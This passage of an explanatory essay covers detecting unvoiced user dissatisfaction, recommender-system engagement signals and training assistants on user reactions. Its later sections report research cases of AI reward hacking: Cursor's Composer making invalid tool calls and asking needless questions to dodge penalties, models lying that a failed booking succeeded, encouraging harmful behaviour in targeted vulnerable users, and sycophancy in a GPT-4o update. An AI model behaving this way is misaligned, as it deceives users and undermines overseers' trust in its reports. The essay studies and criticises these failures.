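The claim also doesn't address what critics of such inference object to. The phone-bill user typed her words to the assistant but hid her disappointment, which TRACE is designed to infer. Someone who minds a company knowing that she was annoyed has little reason to mind less because it learned this from her pauses.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector can be right about most messages and still be wrong in most of its flags. Suppose 178 of 1,000 messages come from dissatisfied users, which is the base rate in Saito and colleagues' data. A detector with a recall of 60% would correctly flag about 107 of them. If its specificity is 80%, it would also wrongly flag 20% of the other 822 messages, or about 164. It would classify about 765 of the 1,000 messages correctly, but about 61% of its flags would be wrong.

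- It flags 60% of the 178 dissatisfied messages, which is about 107.
- It also flags 20% of the other 822, which is about 164.
- Of its 271 flags, 107 are right, or about 39%.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity, the share of flags that are correct is *rb* / (*rb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)). False alarms outnumber correct flags here because far more users are satisfied than dissatisfied. The next table keeps recall at 60%.

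| Share of messages that are dissatisfied | Flags that are right, at 80% specificity | Flags that are right, at 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 17.8% | 39% | 72% |
| 40% | 67% | 89% |

The rate of dissatisfaction in everyday use may well be below 17.8%, because Kim and colleagues set out to collect conversations in which ChatGPT disappointed people. If the rate were 5%, six out of seven flags from the same detector would be wrong, and the chance that a flagged user was dissatisfied would fall from 39% to 14%. With the invented values used earlier for the phone-bill letter, a 39% chance justifies asking the user a question but not rewriting the letter unasked, and a 14% chance justifies neither.

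It is easier to estimate how many messages come from dissatisfied users than to identify which ones do. The detector flags 27.1% of messages when only 17.8% come from dissatisfied users, so a manager who treated the flagged share as the true share would overstate the problem by about half. If the company knows the detector's error rates, it can correct the total by subtracting the 20% false-alarm rate from 27.1% and dividing by the difference between the 60% detection rate and the 20% false-alarm rate, which gives 17.8% again. The correction doesn't show which users were dissatisfied, and it works only if somebody has measured the error rates by asking users and those rates haven't changed since.

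### Who gets misread

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Saito and colleagues tried their outlier method on small sets of Polish, Spanish and Japanese messages. In English, comparing a user's latest message with the previous one had raised one detector to 32.8%, against a base rate of 17.8%. The same approach lost most of that advantage over chance in Polish, where it scored 16.7% against a base rate of 13.2%, and in Japanese, where it scored 30.7% against 26.1%. The gap may partly reflect the size of the data, since the Polish set had only 20 dissatisfied messages and the Japanese set 50, and the researchers couldn't train on either as they had in English.

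Two of their examples suggest that the cues differ too. A Polish user who was unhappy with an explanation of how to allocate parliamentary seats repeated the request almost exactly, and the detector missed it. A Japanese user corrected the assistant with "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television" but hadn't marked its answer as dissatisfying. One person may repeat a request or correct the assistant out of annoyance, while another may do so just to clarify.

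The best evidence on age and gender comes from web search. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (2017) describes an audit of Microsoft's Bing in which the usual measures of satisfaction differed significantly between groups. Most of the differences shrank once the auditors allowed for the circumstances of the searches. They then found no gap between men and women, and older users seemed slightly more satisfied than younger ones. A company that relied on the unadjusted measures could have tried to fix a problem that one group didn't have. The auditors also inferred satisfaction from behaviour, so the audit can't show whether that inference is equally accurate for everyone.

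Neurodivergent users could face a similar problem. Some autistic people write bluntly, some people with ADHD switch topics often, and someone with dyslexia may take a long time over each message. A detector that treats curt wording, sudden jumps or long pauses as displeasure might misread them regularly. Suppose specificity is 60% for one group instead of 80%, and everything else in the example stays the same. The detector would then wrongly flag 329 of the group's 1,000 messages instead of 164, and only about a quarter of its flags for them would be right. If the assistant apologises or asks a question after every flag, these users would get twice as many needless interruptions as everybody else.

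The DeepMind results also varied widely between individuals. Even the combined model, which averaged 80% accuracy, had a standard deviation of 17 points across users, so it may have done little better than chance for some of them.

### Would better models settle the matter?

Newer models have surpassed those used in most of these studies, so scores will probably rise. A better model should be less likely to mistake a pasted line of code for a complaint. But some errors occur because the text lacks the necessary information. In the baseball study, Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4.1 with the newer GPT-5.2 did not help. With the same improved prompt, the share of predictions within one point fell from 69% back to 67%. They argue that no model can eliminate the remaining errors using the comments alone, because fans didn't say how they weighed a long queue against a good game.

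To get this missing information, a company has to collect more about the user. Microsoft's accuracy rose from 71% to 81% when Kiseleva and colleagues added more of people's behaviour, and DeepMind's rose from 70% to 80% when Gooding and Grefenstette added the conversation's shape and timing. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) goes further, arguing that an evaluator should reflect what a specific user prefers and expects rather than the population average. This would reduce some of the unequal errors, since the system would stop classifying a user's usual bluntness as anger. But it would also require a record of how each user behaves when she is pleased and when she is not.

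If nine flags in ten were right, nobody could dismiss the practice as guesswork, and a company that ignored the flags would be neglecting people it had good reason to think it was failing. But a system that accurate would have to detect the phone-bill user's dissatisfaction despite her thanks, perhaps because it had learned from a year of her conversations that she is polite when she gives up. On Munch's view, that accuracy makes the inference more intrusive. Models that could do this should also be better at checking their own letters, which would leave fewer bad ones for such inference to catch.

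## What recommender systems did with unspoken signals

A company that can infer dissatisfaction still has to decide how its software should respond. The longest test of this comes from recommender systems, which choose what people see next on YouTube, TikTok or X. For well over a decade they have learned mainly from clicks, viewing times and skips, since few people say what they think of a post. This has clearly worked for the companies, but it is harder to tell whether it has worked for users, because most of the evidence that they liked the results also comes from their behaviour rather than from what they said.

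### From behaviour to a score

People on X write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025). The feed therefore picks a set of candidates and ranks them. For each candidate, the system predicts how likely this user is to react in various ways, multiplies each prediction by a weight, and adds up the results:

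score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × (expected viewing time) + …

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. It describes a sum of this kind as the typical core of a feed, often with hundreds of further terms. Skips and early exits affect the ranking by changing the predictions. If a user keeps leaving cookery videos after two seconds, the system predicts less viewing time for the next one and ranks it lower.

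The weights matter as much as the predictions. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 27, whether the reply is delighted or furious. A friend's holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.027, or about 0.13. A political insult with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.27, or 0.29. The insult ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

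### How YouTube changed its target

YouTube first treated a click as a sign that the viewer would be satisfied. The company's own account, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, gives the example of somebody who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match and keeps clicking on promising thumbnails, only to find a fan in a bedroom talking about it. Each of those clicks counted in the video's favour, even though the viewer was disappointed. In 2012 YouTube responded to this unvoiced dissatisfaction, fairly successfully, by adding watch time, which favoured videos people kept watching over ones they left within seconds. Views immediately fell by 20%, but YouTube reported that more users kept coming back in the long run.

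Watch time was also a flawed measure because, according to the same account, people sometimes stay up late watching random videos and regret it. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". In Tubefilter (2021), Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the system, ranks satisfaction second only to "responsibility", the company's term for limiting harmful or misleading videos. For example, YouTube doesn't want to recommend a video claiming that the Earth is flat, even if a viewer is very satisfied with it.

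Surveys also need careful wording. People at the workshop said it was hard to get anything but a four or a five on a five-point scale. One YouTube survey addressed this by offering "not good" and then four grades of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding".

Few viewers answer these surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict how the rest would have answered, and it tests the model on answers held back from training. YouTube still infers most viewers' satisfaction, but now from what other viewers said. Such predictions can be weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, compared with the 0.65 that GPT-4.1 achieved on customer-support conversations.

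TikTok normally shows one video at a time, so it records a viewing time for everything it recommends and gets more information from watch time than YouTube's home page can. In a 2020 explanation of its feed, the company gave finishing a longer video as an example of a strong sign of interest. The New York Times reported in December 2021 that the system predicted how long a user would watch each video and whether they would like it or comment on it (recounted in Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

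Ranking on predicted behaviour works well by the companies' usual measures. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. If people spend time only on what they want, these results show that ranking gives them more of it.

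### When a well-meaning platform measures only behaviour

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a feed to a party host who finds an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest who emptied it may have hoped he would take it away. The host means well, but he has assumed that people want whatever they consume. To isolate this mistake, the researchers imagine a platform run solely for its users' benefit that can observe only how long they stay.

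Their user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Four quantities describe a visit:

- *v* is the average value of an item to her reflective self, for as long as she still wants to be there.
- *W* is what she would have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that her reflective self wants another.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks her impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one without deciding to. The researchers call this "moreishness".

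In the first part of a visit she wants to be there. It lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W to her. Then she has had enough, but she stays for as long as each item hooks her. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. So the expected session length *T* and her expected considered benefit *S* are:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, she doesn't open the app. Now let W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and suppose the platform makes its content steadily more moreish:

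| p | Items per session | Considered benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform's engineers see sessions grow from 10 items to 14 and conclude that the feed is improving, while her benefit falls by four fifths. The researchers prove that when only p varies, the value that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero. Here that value is 5/6, which gives sessions of 15 items. Slightly above it, she quits altogether, or goes "cold turkey". Counting returning users wouldn't have warned the platform in time, because in the model she keeps visiting as long as she gets any benefit.

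Sessions can also lengthen for good reasons. If p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.923, she again sees 13 items, but her benefit is 6.5 instead of 2. A platform cannot distinguish the two cases from session length alone. Moreishness is also not always bad, since gripping items are often better. If v rises by 0.4 for each unit of p, her benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then starts to fall.

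The model shows what can happen but doesn't estimate how often. It also assumes that people's real preferences are the ones they hold on reflection. Someone who spends an hour on silly videos after a bad day, and disapproves of it the next morning, may still have needed the hour. But one can doubt that assumption and still accept the practical conclusion that a platform needs some evidence besides engagement, even if only from a small number of users.

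### Can users steer the feed themselves?

In principle, a user could train her feed by refusing the items that tempt her. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much foresight this takes. In the model, one kind of item is tempting and holds everyone's attention longer, but she values the other kind more. The system maximizes engagement and updates its estimate of what sort of user she is from what she opens. Each time she refuses a tempting item, she gives up some enjoyment now in exchange for better recommendations later.

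Call the rewards r(tempting) and r(valued). When other users' habits push the system firmly towards tempting items, refusing them pays only if she looks ahead more than

r(valued) / (r(valued) − r(tempting))

steps. With rewards of 10 and 8, that is 5 steps. With rewards of 10 and 9 it is 10, because each refusal costs her more and gains her less. It is therefore harder to steer a feed away from fairly good items than from rubbish. A user who looks less far ahead takes the tempting item every time, and the system keeps supplying it.

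Shirali finds that a small button helps, even if pressing it takes effort and brings no immediate reward, because it lets the user express disinterest without giving up the item altogether. In the first example, if tempting items hold the user twice as long as valued ones and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort, the threshold drops from 5 steps to 3.5. This assumes that the user knows what she values and that the system uses her click as well as possible.

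Recommender systems have not always acted even on dissatisfaction that users do express. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) analyzed data that 22,722 volunteers shared on their use of YouTube. Mozilla's browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to recommended videos. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension triggered one of YouTube's own controls in the background, chosen at random for each person, or none for a control group. Mozilla checked how often YouTube still recommended videos that were too similar to the rejected ones. Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12%, and "Not interested" 11%.

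These users had voiced their dissatisfaction, but most of what they objected to came back. A YouTube spokesperson, quoted by 9to5Google, said the controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, since that could create echo chambers. This is reasonable up to a point, because someone who rejects one bad football video may still want to see others. But it lets the company decide how broadly to apply a complaint, and the viewer's other behaviour may count against the complaint. Mozilla found that people watched many videos they did not want recommended, including guilty pleasures, clickbait and videos they had clicked by accident.

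A later paper, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), reports a better result for the "Not interested" button. The researchers had automated accounts (a method discussed in a later section) watch 40 videos on a topic and then try to get rid of it. Pressing the button repeatedly removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page but had no significant effect on the suggestions beside a video. They collected this data in August 2022, the month before Mozilla published its results, so the better figure doesn't show that YouTube had fixed the button. A more likely explanation is that, after the initial viewing, the automated accounts only rejected videos on one topic, while Mozilla's volunteers kept watching YouTube.

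In a survey of 300 American users for the same paper, 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Most platforms at the workshop reported that a few percent of their users used such controls, apart from following accounts. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit against the company, only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left it on when it was on by default. The 0.72% figure is clearly a poor measure of how many people wanted like counts hidden, though the 35% figure doesn't prove that 35% did.

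Rare complaints can still improve a feed if the company gives them weight. In 2022 Facebook used clicks on the small "X" beside posts to predict which posts a user would dislike, and added the prediction to its ranking. People's ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content became 8 to 10% less common.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues directly compared behaviour with stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets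 like it.

The table shows the effect of the engagement-based feed compared with the newest-first one, in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
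| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets (political only) | −0.18 SD |

Overall, Twitter's feed was slightly better than the simple one at showing people what they said they wanted, but it did worse on politics, where it selected angrier tweets that readers wanted less. The claim that feeds built on behaviour give people what they hate is therefore too strong, at least for this feed.

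The researchers also re-ranked each person's tweets, about 20 in all, by that person's stated preferences. The resulting feed was happier and less angry, and contained less political hostility. These changes came almost entirely from removing tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People who get what they ask for may therefore hear less from those they disagree with, which is a real drawback, though perhaps an avoidable one. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one reduced the attacks without making the feed more one-sided. The pool of tweets was also tiny, and Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of it, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to pick. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

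Epstein and colleagues suggest a mechanism for the mismatch. In autumn 2024, they studied 715 American users of X and compared the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values the users said they held. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the feed promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with users' stated values. People's likes and reposts fitted their stated values, but their replies fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, presumably because people reply to posts they want to argue with. Since X weights replies heavily, the feed may then show people more posts of that kind.

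The replies may have caused the mismatch, but the data cannot show that they did, and in a replication the feed was slightly aligned with Republicans' values. If replies were the cause, X has misread dissatisfaction by counting users' written objections as interest.

### In defence of watching what people do

A platform that ignored behaviour would serve people worse in some ways, because clickbait does well when early exits aren't counted. *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Chinese app WeChat used early exits in its article feed. About 19% of clicks led to visits shorter than 15 seconds. The team stopped counting most of these clicks as successes and trained the system to treat them much like unopened articles. They made exceptions for very short articles and for people who seldom used the feed.

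They also limited the reward for long visits. Each remaining click got a weight that depended on the time *t* in seconds:

weight = 2.319 / (1 + e^(−(t − 15)/20)) − 0.744

A 15-second visit scores about 0.4 and a one-minute visit about 1.4. Visits of 200 seconds and ten minutes both score about 1.6, so keeping somebody reading beyond a few minutes adds almost nothing to the score. In a week-long test on nearly 5 million users, the share of recommended articles that people opened rose by 2.6%, while the longest visits got shorter. The team accepted that loss because they wanted people to find useful articles efficiently "rather than be stuck in our system". They did not ask readers whether they were more satisfied. Still, this is a good example of a company using silent exits to remove bad recommendations without assuming that more time is always better.

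The short-term effect of a change can also be the opposite of its long-term effect. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its penalties for low-quality posts, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts. After a month these users were more active, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and grown after three months. Companies typically test a change for only one or two weeks before launching it, so they could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion in both cases.

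Surveys have also become a normal part of ranking. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used predictions of how users would answer survey questions about individual posts. Several said that at least one such prediction was correlated with long-term user retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Showing that people are happier overall is harder still. Even a major redesign of Facebook's ranking in 2018 raised the share of users reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being.

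So behaviour has served users well for catching misleading headlines, less well for choosing political posts, and rather badly for measuring whether an evening on the app was worthwhile. Companies improved their systems mostly by also using what users had said, or by giving some behaviour less weight.

### From feeds to assistants

Some of this applies directly to chat assistants. A twenty-message conversation may mean that the user is absorbed, or that they are still trying to get the right answer. Shirali notes that a student may benefit from a long session with a chatbot while an engineer with a quick question does not, and that a therapy chatbot could prolong conversations by affirming whatever users say. The timing problem may be worse for assistants. Facebook's mistake took up to two years to become apparent, while Cursor can use people's reactions to produce a new version of its coding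 model in about five hours.

Other lessons from recommender systems apply less well to assistants, partly because assistants have better ways to learn what users want. A viewer opens TikTok without asking for anything in particular, so TikTok can't check a video against a request, as an assistant can with the phone-bill letter. An assistant can also ask the user in the middle of the task, while a feed has to rely on occasional surveys. And the phone-bill user can write "wrong charge", which is far more informative than any button on YouTube.

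However, an assistant can do more than a feed with what it infers. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that a feed mostly selects from things other people made, while an assistant composes its reply for one person and can shape it around her latest objection. It can infer meaning from her words, remember it in later sessions, and carry it from one part of her life to another, since the same assistant may help with her work, her shopping and her marriage. They present these differences as reasons to investigate, and warn against assuming that assistants will have the same effects as social media.

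An assistant's ability to compose a reply matters most when dissatisfaction goes unvoiced. YouTube can only offer a bored viewer a different video, since it cannot persuade her that the last one was good. If an assistant writes a letter disputing a different charge from the one the user meant, it can add a warm, confident paragraph about why the letter will work, and the user may stop asking.

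## What assistants learn when trained to avoid displeasing users

Training a model on signs of discontent rewards anything that makes those signs rarer, including but not limited to better answers. Let *d* be the share of users who are dissatisfied, and *s* the chance that a dissatisfied user shows it in a way the software detects. Ignoring false alarms, the company sees signs of discontent from a share *d* × *s* of its users. If *d* is 20% and *s* is 50%, that share is 10%. A model gets the same score for lowering it to 5% by halving *d*, as intended, or by halving *s*, which leaves just as many users dissatisfied and makes them harder to find.

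Even a real fall in *d* doesn't always mean the assistant has helped. If the assistant convinces the phone-bill user that her letter is fine, she is no longer dissatisfied, and she may stay content until the phone company rejects her complaint.

Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that defeats the purpose people chose it for. It can happen without anyone planning it, because training makes high-scoring outputs more likely regardless of why they scored well.

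### Two tricks in Cursor's coding model

Cursor's first live training of this kind went well, partly because the task gave the model little room to game the reward. Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key or ignore by typing on. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion scores an average of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore scores best by showing nothing whenever *p* is below 25%.

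The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. The unwanted suggestions were what annoyed them, so reducing rejections, the sign of their discontent, also reduced its cause.

Composer, the model that Cursor described training in March 2026, does longer jobs. When a user asks for a change, it reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson and colleagues train it on real users because they can simulate a programmer's computer much better than they can simulate the programmer. They also keep the cycle to five hours so that each batch of reactions comes from a version of the model close to the one they are adjusting. Training on reactions to an older version would be more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps.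 Before each release, they run the new version through coding tests to catch anything that has got worse.

Users kept 2.28% more of Composer's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, but waiting time also fell by 10.3%. Some users may have complained less simply because the answers came faster.

Composer also learned two tricks during training. One involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding every example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

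Composer's other trick, which looked more like good manners, was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor does want Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became worse than editing. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Engineers noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

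Horvitz's method penalizes needless questions, which stops a program from asking all the time. Composer's reward seems to have omitted that penalty or set it too low. Tab similarly received zero reward for making no suggestion, but this was harmless because nobody had requested one. A programmer who asks Composer for a repair and gets a question still has broken code.

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, including the way the company collects its data, but argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each trick works like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it by definition improves the model.

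That last claim is true but assumes the point at issue. The examples also give the argument mixed support. A user whose task ended in a broken tool call was presumably annoyed, but Cursor's software discarded the example, so the model could not learn from it. Engineers caught the needless questions through monitoring, not through users' complaints. Still, the argument has some force for code, because a programmer usually finds out fairly soon whether a program runs, while someone who asks an assistant whether to leave her husband has no such test. Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as models take on longer jobs, since users will be judging a finished result.

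### Simulated users who could be fooled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when users are easier to satisfy with a bad answer than a good one. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, whom other language models played. In each round the model held conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the new version started the next round. There were four settings:

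- In *therapy-talk*, a user wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and liked replies that encouraged it. The model learned to encourage it.
- In *booking-assistance*, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see that. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through.
- In *action-advice*, a user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and enjoyed it if they did. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
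- In *political-questions*, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, however extreme.

The model had already had safety training and mostly behaved well at first, but harmful habits appeared within a few rounds. The booking case is the closest to masking a fault. A user who hears that the flight is booked is sincerely pleased, so *d* falls, and nothing in the conversation will reveal the problem before the user gets to the airport.

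The researchers also ran therapy-talk with a mixed population, in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, such as encouragement to take drugs, and the other 98% rewarded sound advice. In simplified terms, a model that encourages everyone pleases 2 users in 100, one that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98, and one that can tell the two groups apart pleases all 100. Training produced the third kind of model. It gave most users appropriate advice and encouraged the vulnerable ones, whom it recognised from the descriptions of their character. The researchers got the same result when those descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

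Two obvious remedies helped less than the team had hoped. Mixing in standard safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful encouragement, although it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. Having a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of travelling with lines such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?", which users might mistake for thoughtfulness.

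The users in these experiments were invented, their conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the researchers call the action-advice setting unrealistic. They repeated the main result with larger models of the time, up to 27 billion parameters, but none comparable to those in use in 2026. The experiments also don't directly test training on silence, because the thumbs ratings they used are explicit feedback. The experiments do establish that a small minority of users can be enough to teach a model harmful behaviour if the model can recognise them. An assistant with a long memory of each user has far more to recognise them by than the few lines about character used in these experiments.

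A more recent study with real people gives another reason to doubt filters that look for manipulative language. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the researchers had given the model a hidden aim, for instance to promote risky investments. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Scores from four methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion didn't track how far people's beliefs had moved. The researchers instructed the model to pursue these aims and did not train it on feedback, so the study doesn't show that such training produces hidden aims. But it suggests that a company could filter out every reply that sounds manipulative and still keep some that succeed in manipulating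 users.

### When a response counts as manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". A manipulator changes how someone decides without their noticing, usually by exploiting a weakness, such as guilt or a habit of trusting confident people. They can do this by lying or by telling the truth at a well-chosen moment. By contrast, people who persuade or coerce others do so openly, by offering reasons or taking away acceptable options.

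To identify a manipulative practice, the three philosophers check whether it is hidden, exploits a vulnerability, and targets particular people. Only the first is strictly necessary, and targeting makes the manipulation worse. Their companion article, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), includes all three in its definition of online manipulation.

By these standards, most responses to inferred dissatisfaction are innocent. If the assistant rewrites the phone-bill letter and tells the user, or asks whether she would like a shorter one, she can see what it is doing and decide for herself. But suppose the assistant has a stored profile showing that she stops asking once it sounds certain, and it adds a confident paragraph about why the letter will succeed. She takes the paragraph as an assessment of the letter, but the assistant added it because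 similar paragraphs end her complaints. That influence is hidden, uses her trust in confident advice, and is tailored to her.

However, Susser and colleagues hold that influence is manipulative only if somebody intends it to be hidden, and a company that trained on follow-up messages may not have intended that. But their notion of a manipulative *practice* covers strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A company that had no reason to foresee the confident paragraph was perhaps only careless. That excuse is weaker for a company that has seen its model flatter people into silence and keeps using the same reward.

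Some philosophers deny that manipulation must be hidden. For example, many people would call it manipulative to loudly make a friend feel guilty for leaving a party, even though this hides very little.

### Apps that answer a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, do much the same. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps, exchange four messages and then say goodbye, 200 times on each. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies tried to hold the user back with guilt, pressure or a hint of something interesting to come. The share ran from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and operates as a public benefit corporation, never did this. (Including it lowers the average to 31%.)

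The team then tested five such replies on 1,161 people, who had each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and were free to leave after saying goodbye. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended with one of the replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra seconds spent | Intention to quit |
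|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at "one more thing" to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

A company that counted messages would rank every hook above a polite farewell. Yet the researchers found no sign that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. The hint worked by making people curious, while anger led people to write more messages without staying longer. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a hook, about 75% of participants repeated that they were leaving. One wrote "weirdo...", and a simple engagement measure would count that message in the app's favour, as X does with furious replies.

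These apps also exploit people's politeness to keep them in the conversation. About 43% of those who continued answered courteously, and one person responded to the imaginary grip on their arm by offering to come back after eight that evening.

Users' intention to quit may not protect them from these hooks. Clingy replies put people off, but the hint, which was the most effective hook, caused no detectable increase in intention to quit. A company that tracked both engagement and departures could therefore drop the cruder tactics and keep the hint. The people in these experiments were paid and had no history with the chatbot, so the figures may not apply to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. We also can't tell from the audit whether the companies wrote the hooks deliberately or their models learned them in training.

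The five hooks may not all be manipulation in Susser and colleagues' sense. They conclude that Uber's messages urging drivers to keep earning when they try to log off are not manipulative, because drivers can see the pressure and it is not significantly targeted. Complaining that a user is leaving so soon seems similar. The hint is more plausibly manipulative if the app has nothing particular to say, since the user then stays for a reason the app made up. Participants rated all five hooks as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, which suggests that people ordinarily use the word more broadly than the philosophers do.

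Users say goodbye openly, and a goodbye doesn't mean that they are dissatisfied. But a system trained to prevent early exits would have the same incentive to use hooks when it only inferred that a user was about to leave, and the user would then be less likely to know why the conversation had suddenly become interesting.

### When users said they liked it

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 showed that feedback people give on purpose can also mislead training. OpenAI released the update to its GPT-4o model on April 24 and 25. By April 27 the company could see that the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage,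 and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Because the account was an early assessment of several changes made at once, it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

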